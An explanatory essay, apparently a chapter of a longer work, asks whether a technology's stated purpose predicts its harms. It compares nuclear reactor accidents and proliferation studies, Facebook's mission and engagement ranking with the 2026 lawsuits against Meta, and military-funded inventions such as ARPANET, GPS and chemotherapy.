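The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a water-cooled Soviet type. It used graphite to slow down neutrons, which kept the chain reaction going. The water also absorbed some neutrons, but it absorbed fewer when it boiled into steam, so the reaction sped up and boiled more water. In most Western reactors, the water itself slows the neutrons, so losing water weakens the reaction.

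The RBMK's control rods had a second fault. They had graphite sections at their lower ends, so in some conditions inserting them to stop the reactor briefly raised its power. On the night of 26 April 1986, operators carrying out a delayed test had let the power fall very low and had withdrawn most of the rods to raise it again. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. It had no full containment building to hold in the radioactive material.

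Soviet engineers had noticed the problem with the rods in 1983, while starting up an RBMK in Lithuania. Nobody fixed it before 1986 or made sure that operators elsewhere understood the danger. After the accident, engineers changed the fuel and the rods in the remaining RBMKs, and Russia still runs several of them. The Soviet Union built its other main type of reactor, the VVER, for the same purpose. The VVER uses pressurised water and has never had a comparable accident.

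The worst US accident happened in 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and most later studies found no detectable rise in cancer nearby. A valve of the same kind had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977 and misled the operators there, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

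Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. A 1974 law split the two jobs and gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*). Early on, rapid changes in the industry and a series of accidents overwhelmed the new regulator's staff. After the Three Mile Island accident, plant owners also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at any plant could shut down the rest.

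France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, a larger share than any other country. It built dozens of pressurised-water reactors to a few standard designs, so a fault found in one plant could prompt repairs in many. Fuel partly melted at the Saint-Laurent plant in 1969 and 1980, both times in an older gas-cooled type of reactor that France has since abandoned. No French reactor accident is known to have killed a member of the public.

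The closest comparison comes from Japan, where the same tsunami hit two nuclear plants in March 2011. At Fukushima Daiichi, the sea flooded the backup generators, many of them in basements, and three reactor cores melted. The owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres could hit the site, far higher than it had prepared for, but had put off acting. The safety regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A commission set up by Japan's parliament called the disaster "profoundly manmade".

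The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a tsunami about 13 metres high. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, partly because an engineer named Yanosuke Hirai had insisted on allowing for tsunamis recorded centuries earlier. The reactors shut down safely, and several hundred people who had lost their homes took shelter at the plant. The two plants fared differently mostly because of the height of their sites. Their owners had the same regulator and the same purpose, so neither of those can explain the difference.

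War has since made the safety of some civilian nuclear plants depend on what armies do, a danger that designers hardly considered. In February 2025 a drone pierced the steel shelter over Chernobyl's ruined reactor, and IAEA inspectors found later that year that the shelter could no longer reliably confine radioactive material. In the autumn of 2025 Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, under Russian occupation since 2022, went a month without outside power and relied on diesel generators for cooling. Its six reactors were already shut down, so they needed much less cooling than working ones. Neither event caused a known radiation release.

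### Reactors for war and reactors for profit

All the power plants above had much the same stated purpose, so we can't tell from them whether a different purpose would affect safety. Submarine reactors offer a useful comparison because they power vessels built to carry weapons into war.

The US Navy has operated reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years since the 1950s without a reactor accident that released harmful amounts of radiation. But it lost two nuclear submarines with everyone aboard. When the first, the *Thresher*, sank in 1963, its reactor had probably shut itself down after a seawater leak, leaving the crew without the power to surface. A reactor can therefore contribute to a disaster without releasing any radiation.

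The Soviet navy wanted reactors for the same military purpose and had a far worse record. In 1961 a cooling pipe failed on the submarine *K-19*, which had no backup cooling system. Eight men who improvised one died of radiation sickness within weeks. An accident on *K-27* in 1968 killed nine. In 1985, workers refuelling *K-431* near Vladivostok lifted the reactor lid too far with the control rods attached, causing an explosion that killed ten. The Soviet Union built more nuclear submarines than the United States, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

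Much of the American safety record is due to Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the naval reactor programme for more than three decades. He interviewed the officers himself, had problems reported directly to his office and tested designs on land before sending them to sea. When a submarine reactor cooled by liquid sodium gave trouble in the 1950s, he had it replaced with a water-cooled one. The Soviet navy also had a submarine with liquid-metal cooling, *K-27*, and kept sending it to sea.

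Rickover's methods mattered more than the fact that he worked for the military. The US Army also ran reactors, and in January 1961 a small one in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod too far out by hand. The design let a single rod start a runaway reaction, so an ordinary mistake could be fatal.

The US Navy's nuclear programme is secret and largely regulates itself, so outsiders cannot check its record on smaller incidents. But a large release of radioactive material would have been hard to hide.

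The military and civilian programmes were also closely related. Rickover's team built the first full-scale American civilian plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, and most of the world's power reactors use the water-cooled approach his programme developed for submarines. The RBMK grew out of Soviet reactors that made plutonium for bombs. Both types of civilian reactor had military origins, but their safety records were very different.

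The second comparison concerns profit. From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 power reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the old owners' prices to cover their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety, while others expected better management.

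Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at other reactors over the same years. In a made-up example, if unplanned shutdowns fell by five a year at the sold reactors and by three at the others, Hausman would attribute a fall of two to the sales, because the other three would probably have happened anyway. The safety measures included events that could start an accident, fires, the regulator's penalties and workers' radiation doses. Safety improved after the sales, and the plants produced more electricity.

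In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman concluded more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved. Her explanation is that a competitive market gives managers a reason to avoid safety incidents. A reactor costs almost as much when it is idle as when it runs, so a company that sells power at market prices loses a lot of money each day of an unplanned shutdown.

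The study has three limits. No reactor core melted in either group, so the study can show how often small things went wrong but can only suggest what happened to the risk of a catastrophe. All the plants answered to the same regulator, which could close a careless one, so the result does not show how profit-seeking owners would behave without supervision. Most of the sellers were already companies with shareholders, so the sales changed how owners made money much more than they changed the owners' purpose.

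The profit motive also protects safety less when a plant may soon close. Hausman (2014), in an article for the London School of Economics, notes that the US fleet is ageing and that some plants may struggle to stay profitable. An owner who expects to close a reactor in two years has less reason to pay for repairs that would take ten years to recover their cost.

### From a peaceful reactor to a bomb

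In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. The promise came with no inspections, because the IAEA did not yet exist. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from CIRUS.

India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and argued that it had kept its word. This claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union were both studying the use of nuclear blasts to dig canals and release natural gas. But the same device could have destroyed a city, and in 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the team, said it had been a bomb. After the test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter conditions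 for nuclear exports.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries to share civilian nuclear technology, materials or knowledge, signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann argues that aid makes a bomb cheaper to build, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to build one. If so, aid can lead to a weapons programme even when the supplier means well and the recipient sincerely intends only peaceful use when it signs.

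A government that already wants a bomb also has good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help, and in that case the weapons plan leads to the agreement rather than the other way around. The two cases are hard to tell apart because a government with such a plan hides it.

Other scholars, including Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) in *Correspondence*, soon took up the argument. Matthew Kroenig's research had linked the spread of weapons to a narrower group of transfers: bomb designs and the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. If the danger comes mainly from these transfers, a supplier can share a good deal of other nuclear knowledge while withholding them.

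Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, examined whether countries that build nuclear power stations go on to seek weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries started building power reactors or inherited them, and never pursued a bomb. Of the 17 countries that pursued one after 1954, only five had started an energy programme first, and only Argentina had a power reactor running when its weapons programme began. Historians dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb.

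Miller also compared the chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year. It was 0.51% for countries with a power reactor running or under construction and 0.20% for the rest. This gap is weak support for Fuhrmann, because countries with reactors are also richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. After Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the odds were 1.4 times as high with an energy programme, a difference that could easily be chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of nine versions of the analysis, energy programmes were associated with a slightly lower risk, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine.

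These results rest on very few events. The yearly rates imply about four new weapons programmes in the first group and eleven in the second. Iran is one of the four, although work on its power reactor had stopped when its weapons programme began. Excluding Iran weakens the link considerably, even without adjusting for wealth. Miller's figures make a large effect unlikely but do not rule out a moderate one, and he acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power.

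The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann's data covers nuclear agreements, and more than twenty of the countries in it signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a plant. Miller tests the effect of power stations, so he leaves out research reactors such as CIRUS. Fuhrmann's result is therefore more relevant to a supplier deciding whether to export a research reactor, and Miller's is more relevant to a government worried about a neighbour's new power station.

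Miller argues that he found this result because other governments never took the peaceful purpose on trust. They watched countries with energy programmes closely. In declassified assessments, US intelligence underestimated the weapons work of these countries 15% of the time, compared with 52% for countries without energy programmes. It also overestimated their weapons work far more often, so the lower rate of underestimation reflected suspicion more than accuracy. Countries pursuing a bomb alongside an energy programme faced US sanctions in 29% of years, compared with 9% for those pursuing one without an energy programme. Nuclear power stations also gave foreign suppliers leverage over a country. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear plants would soon provide half its electricity and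 the United States controlled the fuel.

Sweden shows how little the original intent could matter under these pressures. In the late 1940s it designed its nuclear energy programme partly to lay the foundation for a bomb. By the 1960s the programme depended on American technology, and using it for weapons would have put the supply at risk. This was one of several reasons why Sweden gave up the idea. Its programme produced only electricity, whereas India's reactor, supplied on a promise of peaceful use, helped to make a bomb.

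If Miller is right about the cause, the good record of energy programmes will last only as long as the monitoring and the threat of sanctions. In *Toward a More Proliferated World*, the Washington think tank CNAS expected sanctions to lose force as countries learn to work around them and American financial dominance erodes. It also expected rivalry with Russia and China to make it harder to cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons.

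Iran has since strained these restraints with a nuclear programme it has always described as peaceful. Its one working power station runs on Russian fuel enriched to less than 5%, but by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the way to the roughly 90% that bomb makers prefer. Israel and the United States then bombed its enrichment sites. In March 2025, US intelligence agencies had said that Iran was not building a weapon, but the Atlantic Council's *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration* (2026) asserts that Iran remains committed to pursuing one.

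The two assessments differ on what Iran's leaders want, but nobody disputes the enrichment levels inspectors measured. These rose from under 4% to 60% while the stated purpose stayed the same. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium enriched to 60% was.

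## Did social media's mission to connect people foretell its effects?

Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook in 2004 as a website for Harvard students. His company, called Meta since 2021, also owns Instagram and WhatsApp, and more than three billion people use at least one of its apps every day. Court cases and employees' memos have made public much of what its managers measured, decided and knew, so we can learn more about how its mission affected daily work than we can for GM or Eisenhower.

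### How the mission became a score

In *Facebook IPO*, a letter to investors that accompanied the company's first public share sale, Zuckerberg (2012) wrote that Facebook "was not originally created to be a company" and that its mission was "to make the world more open and connected". He added that "we make money to build better services". TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg outlines Facebook's 'social mission'* suggested this might be a warning to shareholders that the company would not put dividends before its mission.

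The founder's warning to investors was weaker evidence of commitment to the mission than it seems, because connecting people was also good for business. Facebook earned most of its money from advertising, so its income grew as more people joined and spent more time there. Keeping the promise to connect people therefore required little sacrifice until the mission and the business conflicted.

In June 2017, after false stories and Russian-run accounts had spread on Facebook during the US election, Zuckerberg changed the company's mission to "give people the power to build community and bring the world closer together" (SiliconANGLE, *Zuckerberg sets new mission for Facebook*, 2017). He told CNN that the company used to think its earlier work would "make a lot of the things in the world better by themselves" (quoted in Slashdot, *Facebook Has a New Mission*). He announced the new mission together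 with tools that showed organisers of Facebook groups when their members were most active (WGBH, 2017). In *Mark Zuckerberg's New Facebook Mission*, Huddleston (2017) wrote that the tools were meant to boost engagement.

*Engagement* means what users do on a platform, such as liking, commenting, sharing and scrolling. A company can count it every hour, but nobody can measure how close together the world is. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts to favour "meaningful social interactions". Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result, which suggests the change was at least partly sincere, but staff were also worried that users were posting and commenting less.

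Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021 show how the ranking worked. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. Quarrels therefore counted as meaningful interaction. A photo of a new baby that got 50 likes and two long comments would score 110 points, while a post accusing a neighbour of theft would score 510 if it got ten likes, ten angry faces and 15 long comments from people arguing. This example is simplified, because the real system predicted how each user would respond and gave extra weight to close friends.

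Facebook's data scientists warned that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company they had started posting more attacks because attacks now reached more people. According to a 2020 internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend one proposed fix if it would noticeably reduce the interaction score.

In September 2020, Facebook engineers cut the weight of an angry reaction in the news feed's ranking to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing material and were just as active as before, according to documents the *Washington Post* reported on. The mission and the business model were the same before and after the change, so neither can explain the improvement.

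In a 2016 memo, Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth argued that connecting people was good even if terrorists used the platform to coordinate a deadly attack, and that this justified the company's aggressive methods of growth. When BuzzFeed published the memo in 2018, Zuckerberg said he strongly disagreed with it. Bosworth said he had written it to provoke debate and had not believed it himself. The memo is therefore poor evidence of what the company's leaders thought, but it shows how an employee could use a kind-sounding mission to argue against caution.

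### Myanmar

Few people in Myanmar had a mobile phone before 2014, when the price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to about $1.50. Millions went online within a few years, most of them through Facebook.

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate, and called for prosecutors to investigate senior generals for genocide. The mission described Facebook as "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response as "slow and ineffective". The investigators did not work out how much of the violence resulted from Facebook posts, and asked for an independent study of that question.

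Researchers and local activists warned Facebook about hate speech in Myanmar from 2013 onwards. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing reported posts spoke Burmese. The army also exploited the platform. According to the *New York Times*, hundreds of military personnel ran pages that appeared to be about pop stars and other harmless subjects, then used them to spread false stories about Muslims.

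Facebook commissioned an assessment from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, and published it in November 2018. Alex Warofka, a manager at Facebook, accepted the assessment's conclusion that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". By then Facebook had banned the commander-in-chief of Myanmar's army and was expanding its team of Burmese-speaking reviewers to about 100.

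Most of this harm was misuse by soldiers and propagandists who wanted the Rohingya gone. Their hatred was older than Facebook. The army had driven out some 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and 250,000 in 1991–92, and mobs and soldiers attacked them again in 2012, when about 1% of Myanmar's population was online. The 2017 campaign might have happened without Facebook. But the company could easily have afforded to hire a hundred Burmese speakers in 2015. Its mission to connect everyone gave it a reason to enter Myanmar quickly, but no particular reason to wait until it could read what its users wrote.

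People in Myanmar have also used Facebook to resist the same army. After the generals seized power in February 2021, protesters organised on Facebook, and the new regime blocked it within days.

### Measuring the effect on mental health

Facebook opened to US colleges in batches from 2004, which gave researchers a natural experiment. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) combined the opening dates with about 430,000 responses to a student health survey. They compared colleges that had just received Facebook with colleges that didn't have it yet, just as Hausman compared reactors that had been sold with those that hadn't.

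Facebook's arrival worsened students' scores on an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the range to a point where about 53% of students were doing better. The researchers estimated that this was roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. They also found signs that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers.

Most of these colleges got Facebook before it had a news feed, a like button or a phone app. If the estimate is right, some harm came from just looking at other students' profiles, before the company built the scoring system that critics blame today.

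Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited more than 2,700 American Facebook users and paid a random group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 elections. Those who left gained about an hour a day, saw more of their friends and family, and reported slightly better well-being. Allcott later led a larger team, working with Meta, that ran a similar experiment with about 35,000 people before the 2020 election and found smaller improvements.

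Several researchers doubt that social media does much harm on average. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge, who think social media has damaged a generation, objected that the analysis lumped social media together with television and games, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. Matti Vuorre and Przybylski later examined Facebook's spread through 72 countries and found no sign that well-being fell as more people joined. In 2024, Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect he could not distinguish from zero.

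*Estimated effects on mental health or well-being, in standard deviations*

| Study | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Braghieri, Levy and Makarin | Facebook arrives at a college | 0.085 worse |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2018 election | Leaving Facebook for four weeks | 0.09 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 election | Leaving Facebook for six weeks | 0.06 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 election | Leaving Instagram for six weeks | 0.04 better |
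| Ferguson | Average of 27 experiments | 0.09 better, but possibly zero |

The estimates differ less than one might expect from the public argument. Ferguson's average is about the same size as the others, and he disagrees mainly about how much to trust it and whether it is large enough to matter.

The average effect can also be small even when a few users are seriously harmed. If one user in 20 became worse off by 1.7 standard deviations, a severe decline, and the other 19 felt no effect, the average decline would be 0.085 standard deviations. These averages don't show whether the harm is spread thinly or concentrated in a few people. Most of the experiments also studied adults, while the public worry is about children.

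### What people got from it

Users value these platforms. In the 2018 experiment, the typical participant wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. People who left knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. Almost half thought it mostly harmed people their age, but only 14% thought it mostly harmed them personally.

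In an almost direct test of the mission, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues asked people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook during the week in 2019 when the country commemorated the Srebrenica genocide. People who left had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than people who stayed, although the researchers had expected a break from divisive posts to improve relations. The effect was strongest among those who lived near few people from other groups, perhaps because Facebook may have connected them to people they would not otherwise meet.

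The price someone puts on a platform can still overstate its benefit, because leaving alone means missing what everyone else is doing. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students about this in 2023. On average, the students wanted $47 to leave Instagram for a month while other students stayed, but they would have paid $10 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave together. A company that judged satisfaction by its number of users would count those students as satisfied.

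### What the company knew

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of the company's internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and US authorities. According to one slide, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the press had left out better news from the same research. On 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, more struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

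These surveys recorded what girls believed about the app, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. But Meta had begun an experiment too. According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, its researchers found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. A spokesman said the method was flawed, but the effect was in the same direction as in the outside experiments.

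Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified in August 2026 that internal studies had found young users had harmful experiences far more often than the company publicly admitted (Michigan Public, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). He also said Meta's designers focused on how often and how long people used its products (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

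Whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers choose which documents to publicise, so the public record probably makes Meta look worse than a random sample of its files would. This is also somewhat unfair to Meta, because a company that never studied its users' well-being would have no damaging research to leak. Other companies that saw what happened to Meta may decide to do less of this research.

### The trials of 2026

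US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers for young users sued over what the companies told the public and over design features such as endless feeds and videos that play automatically.

The first verdict came in New Mexico on 24 March 2026, when a jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by making false or misleading statements and taking unconscionable advantage of children's inexperience (Fortune, 2026). The state had accused Meta of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about harm to children's mental health. Jurors counted 37,500 violations on each of two claims and set the maximum fine of $5,000 per violation, according to MLex, for a total of $375 million.

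In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. He compared its platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). He limited users under 18 in the state to 90 hours a month but did not restrict endless feeds or automatic play, because doing so at Meta and not at its competitors would harm the company. Meta said it would appeal both the verdict and the order.

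On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Jurors answered yes to all seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta. They found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, that it had failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about, and that both the negligence and the failure to warn were substantial factors in harming her. They gave the same answers about YouTube, which Google owns. Ten of the 12 jurors sided with her on every question, according to Good Morning America.

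The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages against the companies (Daily Journal, *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million*, 2026). To award punitive damages, jurors had to find clear and convincing evidence of "malice, oppression, or fraud". In California, malice includes knowingly disregarding other people's safety as well as intending to hurt them. The verdict is therefore compatible with executives having sincerely wanted to connect people while ignoring a danger they knew about.

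Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies a new trial on 9 June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta appealed on 7 July. It maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", quoted in ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). YouTube appealed later that month, Fortune reported.

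In the largest case, 29 states sued Meta in federal court in Oakland, California, accusing it of designing features that drive compulsive use, misleading the public and illegally collecting data on children under 13. The trial opened on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, before a verdict, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general while denying the allegations, and the judge approved the deal the same day. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus $5 billion if its main rivals adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026).

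*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists terms that include a two-hour daily limit for under-18s that only a parent can lift, a block from midnight to 6 am, hidden like counts and an independent auditor. The limit falls to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms. Like Judge Biedscheid, the negotiators evidently expected a company acting alone to lose young users to its competitors.

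In September, a separate New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about subjects including privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. A second Los Angeles trial was due to start in the autumn, but Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, settled on 2 November. Thousands of other suits remain.

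These cases help in judging stated purposes because they include evidence of what Meta said in public while its own staff were reporting problems. They do not settle the scientific dispute about social media's average effect on users. A jury can reasonably find that Instagram harmed one heavy user who started at 11 even if most users are fine, and a settlement proves nothing about cause.

### Wikipedia and other comparisons

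People who blame the advertising business for social media's harms can point to Wikipedia as a contrast. Its stated purpose is to give everyone free access to knowledge. The nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation runs it on donations, and volunteers write and police the articles. Wikipedia is one of the most visited websites in the world, yet it has faced nothing like the lawsuits against Meta.

Wikipedia has failed in ways that resemble Facebook's failures, though. For about a decade, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and slanted its history articles, playing down the crimes of the country's fascist regime during the Second World War. Croatian newspapers exposed them in 2013, and the education minister told pupils not to use the site. The Wikimedia Foundation left each language edition to govern itself, and did not publish an expert assessment confirming the problem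 until 2021. The damage was far smaller than in Myanmar, but in both cases headquarters staff paid too little attention to content in a language few of them could read.

Other platforms combine purpose, funding and product in different ways.

| Platform | Stated purpose | Main funding | What users mostly see | An example of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Bring people closer together | Advertising | A ranked feed | Incitement in Myanmar |
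| YouTube | Give everyone a voice | Advertising | Recommended videos | K.G.M.'s injuries, as the jury found |
| WhatsApp, before 2025 | Private messaging | Its owner, Meta, and business fees | Chats with no ranking | Rumours that led to mob killings in India |
| Mastodon | Social networking without a corporate owner | Donations | Posts in time order | Child abuse images on some servers |
| Wikipedia | Free knowledge for everyone | Donations | Articles they look up | False history in Croatian |

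WhatsApp and Mastodon suggest that advertising does not explain all of social media's harms. In 2018, mobs in India killed more than twenty people after false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp, which then showed no adverts and did not rank messages. In 2023, researchers at Stanford searched some of the largest servers in Mastodon's network for two days and found 112 known images of child sexual abuse. Volunteers ran many of those servers and lacked the detection tools that large companies use.

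Five platforms are far too few to separate the causes. Wikipedia differs from Facebook in its purpose, funding and product, and any of these could explain its better record. Reading an encyclopedia article doesn't prompt a student to compare her body with her classmates', for example, however the site is funded. An encyclopedia that sells advertising would help isolate the effect of funding. Fandom, a company that Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales helped start in 2004, comes close. It hosts volunteer-written sites about games and television and runs many adverts on them, and its users complain mainly about the adverts. That suggests the product matters a great deal, though Fandom's subjects also make its errors unlikely to hurt anyone.

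Purpose may also work through the other two. If wanting to share knowledge leads a founder to refuse advertising, then comparing only platforms with the same funding would miss part of the purpose's effect. Wikipedia's history only partly supports this idea. Bomis, a web company that sold advertising, started the site in 2001, and in 2002 its co-founder Larry Sanger mentioned that Wikipedia might carry adverts too. Many of the Spanish-language volunteers left and set up a rival encyclopedia. The adverts never appeared, and Wales moved Wikipedia to a nonprofit the next year. Because volunteers could copy the whole encyclopedia and continue their work elsewhere, Wikipedia risked losing them if it abandoned its purpose. Facebook's users lacked this leverage because they could not take their friends with them if they left.

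Changes within a single platform are easier to interpret, because the purpose and the owner stay the same. For three months around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to chronological ones. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, and Facebook users saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources. Political attitudes did not measurably change on either platform. A narrower change at WhatsApp worked better. In April 2020 the company stopped users from forwarding a much-forwarded message to more than one chat at a time, and reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70%.

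## Do technologies built as weapons turn out worse than those built to help?

The makers of fertiliser, nuclear power stations and Facebook all said they wanted to help people. Their record cannot show whether a helpful purpose makes harm less likely unless we compare it with the record of technologies built for other purposes. Armed forces have funded a great deal of technology to win wars, and some of it has become useful to almost everyone.

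### Military projects with civilian benefits

In 1969 ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began linking computers at universities and research institutes. Its network, the ARPANET, was the first large one to split messages into small packets that travel separately and rejoin at the other end. ARPA's managers mostly wanted researchers to share scarce and expensive computers. Many people believe instead that ARPA wanted a network that could survive a nuclear attack. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation had proposed such a network in the early 1960s. ARPA's directors disagreed about the purpose. Charles Herzfeld, who approved the project, denied that it had anything to do with surviving an attack, while Stephen Lukasik, who ran ARPA a few years later, wrote that military command and control had justified the money.

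In 1983 the ARPANET switched to the communication rules the internet still uses. Its designers had built it for a small community of researchers and contractors who mostly trusted each other, and had given little thought to users who might attack it. In November 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those on the internet. Criminals have exploited similar weaknesses ever since.

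Satellite navigation had a more plainly military purpose. The US Navy's first system, which began working in 1964, gave missile submarines their position. The Pentagon started its successor, GPS, in 1973, and the programme office's slogan was about dropping five bombs in the same hole. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people, President Reagan promised civilians free use of GPS. The US government still made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000 to keep the best accuracy from its enemies. GPS guides bombs, as its designers intended, but RTI International, a research institute, estimated in 2019 that it had also been worth $1.4 trillion to American businesses.

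Cancer chemotherapy grew out of research on poison gas. Mustard gas, which armies used in the First World War, blistered its victims' skin and destroyed their white blood cells. In 1942 the US government was paying Louis Goodman and Alfred Gilman at Yale to study related compounds called nitrogen mustards. They reasoned that a chemical that kills white blood cells might shrink lymphoma, a cancer of those cells. They tried a nitrogen mustard on mice and then on a man whose tumours no longer responded to radiation. The tumours shrank within days but grew back, and he died that December. In the 1960s doctors began combining a nitrogen mustard with three other drugs, and they eventually cured about half of their patients with advanced Hodgkin lymphoma.

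Wartime secrecy delayed publication of the Yale results until 1946, and it also led to deaths. In December 1943, German bombers attacked the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard bombs. Doctors did not know what had burned the sailors they were treating, and more than 80 patients died.

These successes are as selectively chosen as any list of well-meant disasters. According to the Congressional Research Service, US defence accounted for more than a third of the world's spending on research and development in 1960. Spending on that scale was bound to produce some useful things, whatever their intended purpose. None of the three projects produced a new weapon. ARPA built a communication network, GPS lets people find their location, and the Yale team was studying what a poison does to the body. The projects are good evidence that military money can lead to civilian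 benefits, but they provide little evidence about guns and bombs.

### Weapons whose inventors hoped to save lives

In *Maybe there's a pattern here*, Dynomight describes inventors who hoped for peace, safety or space travel but whose work was used in war. One is Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed his rifle after fighting German invaders in 1941 with too few guns, and who asked in old age whether he was guilty of the deaths it had caused. The essay states well the pessimistic view that inventors' hopes have little effect on how their inventions are used. Its quotations are mostly accurate, but some of the dates and settings are wrong, which affects how well the quotations support that view.

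Richard Gatling patented a hand-cranked gun with six revolving barrels in November 1862. Dynomight quotes him as saying in 1861 that the gun would "enable one man to do as much battle duty as a hundred", so armies could shrink and fewer soldiers would die of disease. HistoryNet traces the words to a letter Gatling wrote to a friend in 1877, after years of selling the gun to foreign armies. A recollection 16 years later is weaker evidence of his purpose than a statement written before he started would be. In February 1864, he recommended the gun to President Lincoln as a means of crushing the rebellion. According to American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun*, he was also offering it to any buyer, including the rebels.

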